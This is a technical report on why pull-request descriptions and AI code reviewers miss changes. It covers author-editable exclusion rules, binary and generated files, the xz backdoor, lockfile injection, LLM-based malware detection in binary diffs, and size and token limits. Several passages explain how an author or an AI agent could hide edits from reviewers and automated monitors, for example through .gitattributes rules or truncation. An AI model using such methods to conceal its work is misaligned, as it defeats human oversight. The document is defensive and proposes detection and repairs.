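1. The rules that hide changes are in the repository.
2. The author of a change can edit the repository.
3. The reviewing tool applies the rules as the author has edited them.

If all three hold, the author of a change can influence what its reviewers see.

Many of the rules are in the repository. Git's are in `.gitattributes`, CodeRabbit's can be in `.coderabbit.yaml`, and CodeAnt AI's are in a folder named `.codeant`. But vendors control the default lists, and no file in a pull request can change GitHub's content exclusion settings. According to GitHub's documentation, only repository administrators and the owners of organizations and enterprises can configure these settings, which GitHub (2026) extended to Copilot code review in June.

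A code author can still affect what gets excluded when the rules are kept outside the repository, because a vendor's exclusion list matches files by name and location, and the author chooses both. An author who puts new code in `generated/` removes it from both CodeRabbit's and Copilot's reviews without editing any rule, and may not realize it.

The second premise is true in nearly every workflow. A contributor without write access to a project can still edit any tracked file in a fork (a personal copy) and propose the result. An AI agent usually works directly in the project directory and, unless restricted, can change both `.gitattributes` and the untracked `.git/info/attributes`.

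Tools differ most in which version of the rules they apply. A pull request proposes merging a head branch, which contains the change, into a base branch, and the author controls only the head.

Git reads `.gitattributes` from the working tree. If the author's branch is checked out, `git diff` applies the author's rules to the whole comparison, including the old versions of the files. GitHub's page on `linguist-generated` doesn't specify which branch's `.gitattributes` applies. A team can find out by opening a harmless pull request that edits one file and marks it as generated.

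According to CodeRabbit's configuration guide, when a member opens a pull request from within the repository, CodeRabbit by default reviews it under the configuration file in that pull request. For a pull request from a fork, it uses the file from the base commit. A member, or an agent working through a member's account, can therefore change the filters for their own review, but an outsider can't.

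In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot code review now reads its custom instructions from the head branch, which holds the author's version, instead of the base branch. The change covers `copilot-instructions.md`, path-specific instruction files, agent skills and `AGENTS.md`. GitHub made the change so that teams can test new instructions without merging them first.

Custom instructions guide a language model but don't filter files, so an instruction to concentrate on one directory may or may not cause Copilot to neglect the others. This makes them weaker evidence for the argument than an exclusion rule would be. The consequences could be larger, though, because administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a repository requires before merging. This setting is in public preview and is off by default.

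The argument therefore holds for local Git diffs and for members' pull requests on CodeRabbit, but not for CodeRabbit reviews of forks or for GitHub's content exclusion. Where it holds, the author can influence what reviewers see but can't control it, because the edit to the rules is itself a change. `.gitattributes` and `.coderabbit.yaml` are text files, and CodeRabbit excludes neither by default. A reviewer who sees the new line `package-lock.json -diff` knows to check that file. An edit to `.git/info/attributes` gives no such warning.

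The vendors' documentation shows that someone could mislead a reviewer in this way, but it reports no cases of anyone doing so.

### Why projects exclude files anyway

Excluding files has benefits. CodeRabbit says that leaving out lockfiles, binaries and generated code keeps reviews "focused and fast", and the user who asked GitLab to minimize generated files did not want to look at massive lockfiles all the time. A person who has to scroll past thousands of machine-written lines may well miss the few that someone wrote by hand.

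Cost is another reason to exclude files. GitHub estimates that one Copilot review uses $0.05 to $1 in credits at the lower of its two effort levels and $0.25 to $5 at the higher one, and that the amount generally grows with the size of the pull request. Some exclusions also protect confidential material. Administrators can use content exclusion to keep a directory away from Copilot altogether, and a summarizer that had to cover every file would remove that protection.

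The case is weakest where a generated file contains something that only a person can check. Testify, a testing library for the Go language, generates much of its code from templates, along with the comments and examples that users read as documentation. Its attributes file, which Chromium keeps in a copy of the project, has these two rules:

```
assert/*.go linguist-generated=false
require/*.go linguist-generated=false
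```

According to a comment above them, the generated comments and examples may not always be correct, so people must review them when they change. Without such a rule, GitHub's automatic detection could collapse the files. The maintainers accept a longer diff because an error in the template or the program that fills it in may be visible only in the output.

Lockfiles and binaries pose a similar problem, since they can determine which code a user runs. A reader doesn't need to see every line of a lockfile to know that it changed, so a tool can keep much of the benefit of exclusion and avoid most of the harm by hiding the file's contents but still listing its name.

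### Repairs

A reviewing tool can take its rules from the base branch, so that a pull request can't change the rules for its own review. Similarly, CodeRabbit lets an administrator select a custom branch that always supplies the configuration file. Git's `--attr-source` option makes Git read `.gitattributes` files from a chosen commit instead of the working tree. A tool that summarizes an agent's work can set this option to the last commit from before the task.

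The disadvantage, which led GitHub to switch, is that nobody can test proposed rules before merging if the tool ignores them. A team can still run a trial review under the new rules and base its decision on a review under the old ones. A tool can also lock only the most important settings. In October 2026, CodeRabbit (2026) added an option that stops authors from using its approval command on their own pull requests. Once a project turns this option on, the configuration in the pull request's branch cannot turn it off.

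Reading the rules from the base branch only delays a new rule. Once someone merges `package-lock.json -diff`, it applies to every later change. A description should therefore always report edits to the rules, including `.gitattributes` in any directory, the reviewers' configuration files and the instruction files they read. The tool has to make this exception after applying all other filters, because a broad pattern such as `*` in an attributes file also matches that file.

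Quoting the edited line is often not enough, since a pattern does not show which files it affects. A summarizer can work that out in four steps:

1. List every changed path with Git's raw format, which attributes do not alter.
2. Look up each path's attributes under the rules from before the task.
3. Look them up again under the current rules.
4. Report every path for which the answers differ.

If the agent had added the `-diff` rule during the logging upgrade, the description could then read: "`.gitattributes` now suppresses the text diff of `package-lock.json`, which this task also changed." The description should also name any path on the raw list that the summarizer excluded, along with the rule that excluded it, even if the summarizer never opened the file.

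Local settings need a separate check because Git gives `.git/info/attributes` precedence over tracked attributes files, even with `--attr-source`. A recorder can save that file, the global attributes file and the diff drivers in Git's configuration before the task, then compare them afterward. If it runs the summarizer in a fresh clone, the original repository's `.git/info/attributes` has no effect, but the user's global settings still apply.

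## Binary files, generated files and lockfiles

A reviewer can learn little from some files even when no rule hides them. The compressed test log from the logging upgrade is unreadable in its stored form, and few people will read several hundred changed lines of `package-lock.json`. Descriptions usually reduce these changes to "updated a test fixture" and "refreshed dependencies".

How a summarizer can replace such a line depends on the file. It has to decode an opaque file, which is one whose stored form a reviewer cannot read as text, such as a compiled program, an archive or a serialized model. Generated text needs no decoding, and the summarizer can run the generator again and compare the results. Such text includes minified JavaScript, which a tool has squeezed into a few long lines with shortened names, and protocol stubs, which a compiler writes from a specification of the messages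 that two programs exchange. A lockfile is also machine-written, but much of its content comes from a package registry, the server that holds published packages, so the summarizer has to look up its entries there.

### How Git recognizes a binary file

If no attribute determines whether a file is binary, Git treats it as binary when a NUL, a byte with the value zero, occurs in its first 8,000 bytes, according to Git's *xdiff-interface.c*. Compiled programs and compressed data contain many NULs, while ordinary text has none. Other tools use the same rule, including OCaml's *package patdiff*, a separate comparison program whose 8,000 limit comes from Git, according to a comment in its source code. Git also treats every file above a certain size as binary, and a patch to Git's *core doc* gives the default threshold as 512 MiB.

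The test ignores the file's name and format, and it can mistake binary files for text or text files for binary. According to Git's manual, Git can treat a file as text when its binary data comes after a readable beginning. A program encoded in base64, which uses only printable characters, also passes as text although nobody can read it. Short binary files can pass by chance. In random-looking data, each byte has a 255 in 256 chance of not being a NUL, so 200 bytes have about a 46% chance of containing none. For 8,000 bytes, the chance is about 1 in 40 trillion.

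Git can also make the opposite error and treat source code as binary. If a faulty editor or a change of encoding leaves a single NUL byte near the top of a script, Git replaces the whole diff with a message that binary files differ. Running `git diff --text` restores the line-by-line diff, and a summarizer can use it whenever Git treats a file with a source-code extension as binary.

That statement doesn't show the file's format, its size, or whether one byte changed or all of them. `git diff --stat` adds the old and new sizes. According to Git's manual, the machine-readable `--numstat` prints two dashes in place of the line counts. A summarizer that reads the dashes as zeros and ranks files by changed lines will put a replaced 40-megabyte program below a corrected typo.

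All of this information is lost when the diff is rendered. The diff's header still contains the shortened hashes of both versions, so a program can use them to fetch both versions from the repository and decode them.

### The xz backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund noticed that logins over SSH, the usual protocol for remote access, were using too much processor time on his Debian test systems. A refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the cause was hidden code in liblzma. According to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, the code let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected machines, and a maintainer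 using the name Jia Tan had worked for three years to insert it. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two compromised releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, to late February and March 9.

Most of the backdoor was in two compressed test files that the maintainer had committed to the repository. An altered build script, included only in the release tarballs (the source archives that a project publishes with each version), extracted the hidden code from those files and added it to the library.

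These places correspond to different gaps. Git recorded the test files, and any list of changed files would have included them, but their contents were lost in rendering. The altered version of the build script was not captured because it was not in the repository. Someone who read every changed line of text in the repository would have found neither part.

The test files also looked normal for this project, because a compression library needs damaged archives to test how it handles them. According to the directory's README, which Cox (2024) quotes in *The xz attack shell script*, many of the files had been made by hand in a hex editor and "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". The test directory had existed long before Jia Tan became involved.

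Then the attackers had to replace the files because the hidden code had a bug. In their commit message, they said that the originals had been generated from random data on one machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed so that others could reproduce them. A summarizer would have had only this message and, for each file, a notice that the binary files differ, so it could have done little more than repeat the cover story. A better description would have separated the message's claim from the evidence in the diff: "The author states that these files were regenerated with a fixed seed. Nobody has checked their contents."

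Two simple checks would have given reviewers reason for suspicion without decoding the files. The first is to search the tests for the new files' names, which could have shown what Freund pointed out, that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. An attacker can defeat this check by adding a trivial test, but it takes almost no effort to run. The second is to ask for the generator and the seed, which the author should be able to supply if a constant seed makes the files reproducible, as the commit message claimed.

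### Decoding by fixed rules

For most opaque files, decoding is routine. The best-known general tool is diffoscope, which developers in the Reproducible Builds project wrote to find out why two builds of the same program differ. It works recursively:

1. Identify the format of both files.
2. If they are archives or other containers, unpack them, pair up the members and start again with each pair.
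3. If they are in another known format, convert them to text with a suitable tool, such as a disassembler for compiled code or a text extractor for PDF documents.
4. If nothing else works, print the raw bytes in hexadecimal.
5. Compare the resulting texts line by line.

For `sample.log.gz`, the procedure decompresses both versions and compares the resulting logs. The summarizer can then replace "updated a test fixture" with "the sample log now has 12 more lines, in the format of version 3.8". For a software package, the output might show that one configuration file has changed in an archive within the package. Git's text conversion, by comparison, runs only one program on each file and does not repeat the process on files inside it.

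This method would have worked less well on the xz test files. One was deliberately corrupt, so an ordinary decompressor would probably have failed and diffoscope would have printed hexadecimal. The other did decompress, but the attackers had scrambled the part they needed, so the result would have looked like noise. A summarizer should report "this file does not decode as its name suggests", but in a directory of intentionally broken archives, that line would also appear for harmless files.

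The method works much better on the finished library, because hidden code must be in executable form to run. Malka compared a clean and a backdoored build of liblzma. The backdoored build was 258K, while the clean one was 210K. It also contained three extra function or variable names, including `_get_cpuid`, which analysts of the backdoor had already documented.

A rule-based tool gives the same output every time and doesn't invent anything, but it also doesn't explain the changes it shows. For example, a compiler upgrade can change nearly every line of a program's disassembly without changing what the program does, and the reader has to work that out without the tool's help.

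### Summaries of compiled code

Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, tried to automate the explanation. Their system takes two versions of a compiled program and processes them in four steps:

1. Ghidriff, a comparison tool based on the decompiler Ghidra, converts both versions into approximate source code. It discards functions that match exactly and lists the others as added, deleted or modified.
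2. A language model summarizes each listed function. It begins with those that call no other listed function, so that it has their summaries when it reaches their callers.
3. The model rates each function in five categories, and a formula turns the ratings into a functional sensitivity score (FSS).
4. A model reads the five or ten functions with the highest scores and labels the update malicious or benign.

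The categories are sensitive behavior (B), sensitive resources (R), and the possible impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each rating has a numerical weight:

| Category | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, R | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| C, I, A | 0 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The formula combines them as follows, rounding the result up to one decimal place:

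```
S   = 1 - (1 - B)(1 - R)
M   = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)
FSS = 5.3 S + 6.1 M     (0 if M = 0)
```

For example, a function might read passwords and send them over the network. If the model rates its behavior medium, its resources high, its impact on confidentiality high and its other impacts none, S is 1 − 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.74 and M is 0.56. The score is 3.922 + 3.416, which rounds up to 7.4. Because the factors multiply, one high rating can raise S or M substantially. A drawback of the last condition is that a function scores zero if the model rates all its impacts "none", however sensitive the resources it uses, and will probably be left out of the final step.

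To test the system, Udeshi and colleagues collected 104 versions of six open-source programs: gzip, openssl, tar, sqlite, microhttpd and paho-mqtt. These gave 98 updates from one version to the next. For each update, they compared the old version with the clean new version and with three infected ones, which contained ransomware, a remote access trojan or a botnet client. This made 392 comparisons with 46,023 functions. The malware ran only when given a specific trigger, such as an unusual command-line option.

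The best configuration used GPT5 mini, the five highest-scoring functions and the program's changelog. Of the updates it called malicious, 98% were malicious (a precision of 0.98), and it caught 64% of the infected updates (a recall of 0.64). Recall fell to 0.58 without the changelog, and to 0.60 with ten functions instead of five, possibly because the extra functions distracted the model. Recall with the smaller GPT5 nano never got above 0.36.

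Even the best configuration missed more than a third of the infected updates, so a "benign" label is weak evidence that an update is safe. Precision would also be lower where malware is rarer than in the benchmark, in which three quarters of the comparisons contained it. The overall figures imply at least three false alarms among the 98 clean updates. If the same rates held where one update in a thousand is malicious, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

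The scores look more useful than the labels. With GPT5 mini, the median score of malicious functions was 3.0 points above that of benign ones. Across the five models tested, this gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 points, although the two groups' scores overlapped for every model except GPT5 mini. A reviewer can use the scores to decide which functions to read first, even without trusting the labels.

The xz case supports the same conclusion. Udeshi and colleagues compared liblzma in version 5.4.7 with liblzma in the compromised 5.6.0. Of the 79 functions in the comparison, both GPT5 and GPT5 mini ranked the relevant malicious ones in their top five. GPT5 called some of the behavior "atypical for liblzma" and labeled the update malicious, whether it read its own summaries or GPT5 mini's. GPT5 mini labeled the update malicious when it read GPT5's summaries but benign when it read its own. Since GPT5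 mini's summaries contained enough evidence for GPT5 to identify the update as malicious, GPT5 mini's mistake was in judging that evidence.

This test is favorable in several respects. The backdoor had been public for more than a year, and the models may have encountered descriptions of it in training. The system also analyzed the built library rather than the test files in the repository, which Ghidra could not have analyzed because they were not programs. Outside the xz case, the benchmark has only three pieces of malware, each added to the program as a separate source file, and one compiler built everything. Malicious edits spread through existing functions could be harder to find. However, Udeshi and colleagues ran the full benchmark only on small models from 2025 because of the cost, and later models may do better.

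### Does regeneration make review unnecessary?

Many developers would say that nobody should review generated files. If a machine can rebuild a file from its source byte for byte, the file contains only what the source and the generator put there, so reviewing the source is enough.

The argument is sound if someone has reviewed the source, the generator always produces the same output from the same input, and the generator is trustworthy. Minified code and protocol stubs often meet these conditions, provided the project pins the generator's version. The summarizer can then write "`dist/app.min.js` is identical to a fresh build from `src/`", which is more useful than ten thousand characters of minified code. If the file differs from the fresh build, the description should report the differences, since someone may have edited the output by hand or used another version of the generator.

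A match shows only that the output corresponds to the source. It doesn't rule out an error in a template, like those Testify's maintainers look for, because the error reappears in every rebuild.

Malka tried regeneration on xz by building the library twice, from the release tarball and from the source archive that GitHub generates, and comparing the two results. Comparing the tarball directly with the repository would raise constant false alarms, because maintainers often have good reasons to add files such as manual pages and ready-made configuration scripts. Additional manual pages don't affect the compiled library, but a backdoor should.

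At first the two builds of the compromised version were identical, because the hidden script activated the backdoor only when it detected a build for certain Linux distributions, and Malka was using another one, NixOS. The libraries differed after he set the variable that the script checked for, which he could do because he already knew how the backdoor worked. A team without that knowledge would have had to build the library in the same environment as the affected distributions. Regeneration tests only one set of build conditions at a time, so the description should state those conditions.

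The argument is harder to apply to software that doesn't build reproducibly. A build can include the current time, the path of a temporary directory, or files in whatever order the disk returns them, so two untampered builds can differ. Malka rebuilt the basic build environment of NixOS from 17 revisions between 2017 and 2023. XZ Utils was reproducible every time, but 12 of the revisions had one or two packages that were not. The gcc compiler was not reproducible from 2017 to 2021, and the bash command shell was not reproducible until 2019. gcc is an especially awkward exception because it produces other programs, which makes it one of the programs a defender would most want to check.

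Malka proposes using the check for packages that have been reproducible for a long time, since the exceptions change little from year to year. For the others, a tool such as diffoscope can show whether two builds differ only in a date or also in executable code. The yes-or-no test is unusable for these packages, but the tool shortens the review that somebody still has to do. The lasting fix is to remove the cause of the differences, as the database project PostgreSQL did when it made its tarballs reproducible so that anyone can verify them.

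Some files, such as the hand-made xz archives, have no source to rebuild from. A trained model is a similar case, because a second training run rarely produces exactly the same weights. Checking these files requires decoding them, testing their behavior, or having a trusted record of where they came from.

The generator also remains a weak point. In a thought experiment, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into programs and into every new version of itself, so that nothing suspicious appears in any source code. Malka concedes that his method assumes no similar attack has happened, because the second build relies on tools that depend on the first xz. He considers such an attack extremely complex.

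Regeneration therefore means reviewers don't have to read some outputs, but they still have to check the input, the generator and the build conditions. It also works badly for lockfiles. If a project accepts any version 3 of a library, the package manager may choose 3.8 today and 3.9 tomorrow. A regenerated lockfile often differs from the original for this reason, so a difference doesn't show whether someone tampered with the original.

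### What a lockfile entry fixes

In npm, the package manager for JavaScript, the entry for the upgraded logging library would look roughly like this, with placeholders in angle brackets:

```
"node_modules/example-logger": {
  "version": "3.8.0",
  "resolved": "<registry>/example-logger/-/example-logger-3.8.0.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-<88 characters>"
}
```

The `version` field records which release the package manager chose, and the `resolved` field is the address of the archive to download. The `integrity` field contains the name of a hash function and the archive's hash. When npm installs the package, it hashes the file it received and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash.

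Checking the hash protects against a damaged or substituted download, but the hash only has to match the archive at the given address. Anyone who edits the lockfile can change both the address and the hash. The installation then succeeds with a different archive, while `version` still contains the same number and `package.json`, the hand-written list of dependencies, stays unchanged. Security researchers call this lockfile injection. It is easy to overlook because the two changed lines look like those of an ordinary upgrade, and some AI reviewers skip the file by default.

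The remedy is to resolve each changed entry independently. For every name and version, a program asks the registry for the published address and hash and compares them with the lockfile. For example, `npm view example-logger@3.8.0 dist.integrity` prints the hash that the registry holds. The combination of changed fields indicates what to ask:

| Fields that changed | Usual explanation | What to check |
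|---|---|---|
| Version, address and hash | An ordinary upgrade | Does the registry list the same hash for this version? |
| Address only | A company mirror or a new registry | Does the project use this server? |
| Hash only | A newer hash function | Does the new value match the registry? |
| Address and hash, same version | A move to another source | Why does the same version need a different archive? |

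The linter lockfile-lint automates part of this. It can check that every address uses an encrypted connection and belongs to a permitted server, and that the package name in the address matches the entry. These checks run in seconds without network access, but they don't establish that the hash is the published one. Private packages and dependencies that come directly from a Git repository need separate rules, because the public registry has no entry to compare them with.

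Neither a linter nor a registry lookup detects malware published under the package's real name, because the address and hash are correct. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) cites a count of 17,954 new malicious open-source packages in the first quarter of 2025. Finding such malware requires inspecting the package's contents. A summarizer can compare the source code of the old and new releases and report when a package gains an install script, which runs automatically during installation. In npm's lockfiles, that change can appear as a single added line, `"hasInstallScript": true`.

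### One line against a thousand

GitHub's dependency review is in effect a dedicated summarizer for these files. It compares the manifests and lockfiles before and after a pull request and lists the packages added, removed or upgraded, with their licenses and known vulnerabilities. An accompanying check can block the merge if a new dependency has a serious vulnerability. For the logging upgrade, the review might reduce hundreds of changed lines to a list of 40 packages.

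This list is much better than "refreshed dependencies", but it compares packages by name and version, so it misses an entry that keeps both and points to another archive. Vulnerability data also covers only known vulnerabilities, so it may miss a malicious release that is hours old. A team should therefore run dependency review together with a comparison of addresses and hashes.

Line counts are a poor guide to importance here. Suppose an agent changes 1,000 lines of a lockfile, all routine upgrades that match the registry. In the same task, it changes one line of `src/logger.js` from `redact: true` to `redact: false`, and the service starts writing customers' passwords to its logs. A description that gives each file space in proportion to its changed lines will be almost entirely about the lockfile. The same problem can occur within a lockfile, when one changed server address matters more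 than 999 other changed lines.

A pilot study by Zhao and colleagues gives some idea of how much irrelevant material can hurt detection. They gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 50 samples of malicious code in each of five languages. Each sample came in three forms: the whole repository, only the files with security-relevant function calls, or a short excerpt with the malicious logic. For JavaScript, the model missed 16.3% of the samples when given whole repositories, 14.6% with selected files and 2.0% with excerpts. For Python and Go, it missed none in any form, apart from inputs that were too long to process. People who already knew where the malicious code was had prepared the excerpts by hand, so the 2.0% is close to a best case. The pilot also included no harmless code, so it can't show how often short excerpts would cause false alarms.

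The practical lesson is to let a program verify and group the routine changes before the language model writes anything. The model then receives the source edit, the exceptions and one line for everything that passed. For the logging upgrade, the result could be:

> This change upgrades the logging library from 3.4 to 3.8 and adapts the calls in `src/logger.js`. The lockfile has 38 other upgrades, and all addresses and hashes match the registry. Two packages are new, and one of them runs a script during installation. The sample log has 12 more lines.

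The second sentence describes 38 changes generically, but a reader can rely on it because it names the check that the changes passed. If the program had not contacted the registry, the summarizer would have to leave out the clause about that check.

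## Size limits and token budgets

Tools can also miss readable changes when there are too many of them. Code hosts stop displaying a diff past a certain size. A summarizer built on a language model has to fit its input into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model accepts at once.

Unlike an exclusion list, which treats a file the same way every time, a size limit makes the result depend on what else is in the diff. A two-line edit that every reader sees in a small pull request can therefore disappear from a large one.

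### What code hosts leave out

GitHub's *Repository limits*, GitLab's *Diff limits administration* and, for Bitbucket Cloud, Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs* give these figures for pull requests, which GitLab calls merge requests:

| | GitHub | GitLab (defaults) | Bitbucket Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diff | 20,000 lines or 1 MB | 50,000 lines or 200 KB | 8,000 changed lines |
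| One file | 20,000 lines or 500 KB | No separate limit | 2,000 changed lines or 100 KB |
| Number of files | 300 | 1,000 | 200 |
| When files stop opening automatically | After 400 lines or 20 KB of one file | At 10% of any limit | At any limit above |
| Past the limit | GitHub omits the excess | "Too large", with no way to expand | Files load one at a time |

A diff can reach GitLab's 200 KB limit well before its limit of 50,000 lines. If a line averages 40 bytes, a diff reaches 200 KB after about 5,000 lines, and GitLab starts collapsing files at a tenth of that size. Administrators of self-managed installations can raise the limits to 500 KB, 3,000 files and 100,000 lines, but users of GitLab.com can't.

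When a Bitbucket diff passes a limit, a reader can still open every file, but the interface may not make clear that the diff hit a limit. An entry in Atlassian's issue tracker, *Increase Limits for viewing content and diffs*, includes a request to replace the error message "Something went wrong" with one about the limit.

GitLab applies its diff limits to the API endpoints that return diffs, and most of GitHub's diff limits also affect its API. A summarizer that reads a pull request through one of these APIs may receive only part of the change record and treat it as complete.

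Skara, a bot that checks pull requests for OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, wrongly marked a backport as clean, according to Song (2025) in *RFR*. A backport applies an existing change to an older release, and a clean one needs no alterations. The pull request changed 8,082 files, but the code host returned only 3,000 of them, so Skara couldn't compare the rest. Song changed the bot to check the size first and, if a pull request is too large, to post a warning instead of a verdict.

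OpenJDK keeps its code on GitHub, and 3,000 files is ten times GitHub's published limit of 300 files per diff. Different API calls can evidently have different limits, so developers should test the exact call that their summarizer uses. A safer method is to clone the repository and run `git diff`, since Git has none of the hosts' display limits. Comparing the clone's file count with the API's also shows whether the API's answer was incomplete.

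### How PR-Agent shortens a large pull request

Even with the complete diff, a summarizer may have more text than it can send to the model. PR-Agent, an open-source reviewer that also writes pull-request descriptions, has a documented procedure for this. The company Qodo originally developed the tool, and Qodo's *Compression strategy* describes these steps:

1. Exclude binary files and files that are not code, such as images and PDFs.
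2. Group the remaining files by language, starting with the most common language in the repository.
3. If everything fits into one prompt, send it with three lines of context above and below each change. Otherwise, continue with the next step.
4. Move deleted files to a separate list, and remove every hunk that only deletes lines.
5. Within each language, sort the files by token count, with the largest first.
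6. Add the diffs to the prompt in this order until it comes within a set distance of the maximum.
7. List the other changed files by name, then the deleted files if there is still room. At the maximum, stop and skip the rest.

A file can therefore reach the model as a diff or as a name, or not at all.

Qodo tries to fit as much relevant information as possible into one prompt, and preferring additions is reasonable for a tool that mostly looks for mistakes in new code. A team that removes an obsolete feature can delete thousands of lines that nobody needs to read. But some deleted lines prevented something. If a developer replaces a strict check with a weaker one, step 4 keeps the hunk because it contains an added line, but it drops the hunk if the developer deletes the check and adds nothing nearby.

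PR-Agent still uses this approach. Qodo has handed the project to its community, but the README still lists compression and "token-aware file patch fitting" among the core features. According to the README, each tool makes a single call to the model, so a large pull request still has to fit into one prompt. The README doesn't repeat the individual steps, and details such as the sorting order may have changed.

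### A deleted check and a short configuration file

This example uses invented numbers to apply the procedure to a web shop whose repository is mostly JavaScript. The prompt has room for 10,000 tokens of changes, and PR-Agent stops adding diffs at 9,000 to leave space for the lists.

| File | Change | Tokens in the diff | Tokens after step 4 | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src/orders.js` | New discount rules | 5,200 | 5,200 | The full diff |
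| `src/routes.js` | Two new routes, and one authorization check deleted elsewhere in the file | 3,400 | 3,100 | The diff without the deleted check |
| `src/format.js` | Functions renamed | 650 | 650 | The full diff |
| `config/access.yaml` | `anonymous_read` changed from `false` to `true` | 90 | 90 | The name |
| `src/legacy.js` | File deleted | 1,500 | 0 | The name |

The original diff has 10,840 tokens, which is too many for one prompt. Step 4 removes the 300 tokens that show the deleted authorization check and keeps only the name of `src/legacy.js`. PR-Agent then adds the three remaining JavaScript files, which take up 8,950 tokens. Adding the 90-token configuration file would bring the total to 9,040, which is over the limit, so PR-Agent lists that file by name only.

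A model could describe this input as "Adds discount rules and two routes, renames formatting functions, updates the access configuration and removes legacy code." Every part of that sentence is correct. The reader learns that the access configuration changed, but not that visitors can now read data without logging in. The description omits the deleted check because the model never received it.

Comparing file names would not reveal the loss either. The description covers the two new routes in `src/routes.js`, so the file looks accounted for. A program has to compare the record with the description hunk by hunk to find the deleted check.

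The deletion of `src/legacy.js` caused the problem, although it has nothing to do with authorization. If the developer had put it in a separate pull request, the other four files would have come to 9,340 tokens and fit into one prompt. The model would then have received both the deleted check and the new configuration value.

It would also have helped to keep the deletion-only hunks and start with the smallest diffs. The configuration file, `src/format.js` and `src/routes.js` would have taken 4,140 tokens, leaving 4,860 for `src/orders.js`, the largest file, so the model would have missed only its last 340 tokens. This order fails when hundreds of tiny edits use up the space that the main change needs. A tool can avoid both failures by reserving a small share of the prompt for every changed file before it divides up the rest.

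### Shortened command output

Agents that describe their own work often run Git commands to see what they changed. Some agent tools shorten the output before the model receives it. The source code of Agent File Tools' *agent-file-tools 0.20.1*, a code-analysis package for AI agents, has fixed rules for this:

| Output | What remains | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| `git status`, longer than 1,024 bytes | Ten entries in each section | "... and N more" |
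| `git diff`, more than 20 hunks | The first five files | "... and N more files changed" |
| A hunk with more than 30 lines after its header | The first 30 lines | The number of lines left out, with counts of those added and removed |
| `git log`, more than 20 commits | The first 20 commits | "... N more commits" |

Diffs of up to two hunks and 5 KB pass unchanged. If a longer diff still exceeds 16 KB after the other cuts, the package keeps about 7 KB from each end and removes the middle.

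Git normally lists files by path, so alphabetical order determines which entries remain. After a task that creates 40 new files, the model receives ten of their names in `git status` and the line "... and 30 more". If it bases the description on this output, it can state the correct total but can't name most of the files.

The notices are useful because an agent can rerun the command on a single directory to get the missing entries. However, the package counts the missing files before it cuts the middle out of a long diff, so the number in the notice doesn't include any file that the cut removes entirely.

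*Building an internal agent* describes a method that keeps the full output available. When a tool's output exceeds 10,000 tokens, the agent receives the first 1,000 and can read the rest from a virtual file. However, the agent has to decide to open that file, and the first 1,000 tokens of a long diff may cover only one or two of the changed files.

Long sessions create another gap because many agent programs shorten a conversation's history when it nears the limit of the context window, a step called compaction. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) framework for evaluating AI models, offers several compaction methods. One of them removes content such as tool call results from the history, according to AISI's *Compaction*. Atlassian's *Agent Context Pruning* recommends keeping the beginning of a session and its latest exchanges and compacting the "bulky middle" first.

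This is sensible for continuing the task, since the agent most needs its instructions and current work, but it is less suitable for describing the whole task afterward. In the logging upgrade, the conversation may be a summarizer's only source of information about the nightly job. If the agent added the job halfway through a long session, compaction may have removed the command and its result. A program that logs each command outside the conversation as the command runs would still have both.

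### Do longer context windows solve the problem?

Kredo, in *Can Qodo Merge handle large PRs?*, recommended models with context windows of 32,000 or 100,000 tokens for large pull requests. Context windows have quickly grown far larger since then, and one could argue that compression will soon be unnecessary.

A larger context window helps with the simplest problem, input that doesn't fit, but 200,000 tokens was still too small for some uses of omni-dev, a tool that writes pull-request descriptions and sends the model every commit's complete diff. According to its documentation, a branch with many commits (67 in the example) could exceed that limit. The fixes under consideration included cutting each diff to a set number of lines and replacing older commits' diffs with `git diff --stat` output, both of which would drop details.

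A larger context window can't recover data lost before it reaches the model. The code host would still have returned only 3,000 of the 8,082 files to Skara. The limits in Agent File Tools are constants in the source code, so they don't change with the model.

Models can also miss things in input that does fit. The pilot study by Zhao and colleagues (August 2026), which gave DeepSeek-V3 malicious code as whole repositories, selected files or short excerpts, provides some evidence. For all 250 samples together, they report these results:

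| Input | Too long to process | Reported miss rate | Misses, calculated from the results for each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 25.2% | 4.1% | 9 of 187 |
| Selected files | 9.6% | 3.4% | 9 of 226 |
| Short excerpt | 0% | 0.5% | 1 of 250 |

The reported miss rates don't quite match the results for the five languages, which give 4.8%, 4.0% and 0.4%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

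When given whole repositories, the model failed to identify 72 of the 250 samples, 63 of which were too long for its context window. A larger window could have prevented most of these failures if the model understood the longer input, but not the nine in repositories that did fit.

Length may not have caused those nine misses. Seven were in JavaScript, whose samples were the shortest of the five languages, averaging 1,085 lines. The PHP samples averaged 7,704 lines, yet the model missed only one of the 27 repositories it could process. The type of malicious code may matter as much as the amount of text around it. Still, the model missed far fewer JavaScript samples in the short excerpts, so removing unrelated code appears to help. DeepSeek-V3 was not the strongest model available even then, and newer models may handle long inputs better.

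More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026), AI reviewers detected 16–22% of malicious changes when they reviewed a long series of pull requests together, compared with 50–60% when they reviewed each request separately.

Cost also gives developers a reason to shorten the input. Zhao and colleagues estimate that analyzing a million repositories in full would cost more than $26,000, compared with $625 for short excerpts. The difference matters to a company that scans all of GitHub, but for one pull request it is a few cents, which is a weak reason to leave an authorization check out of the input.

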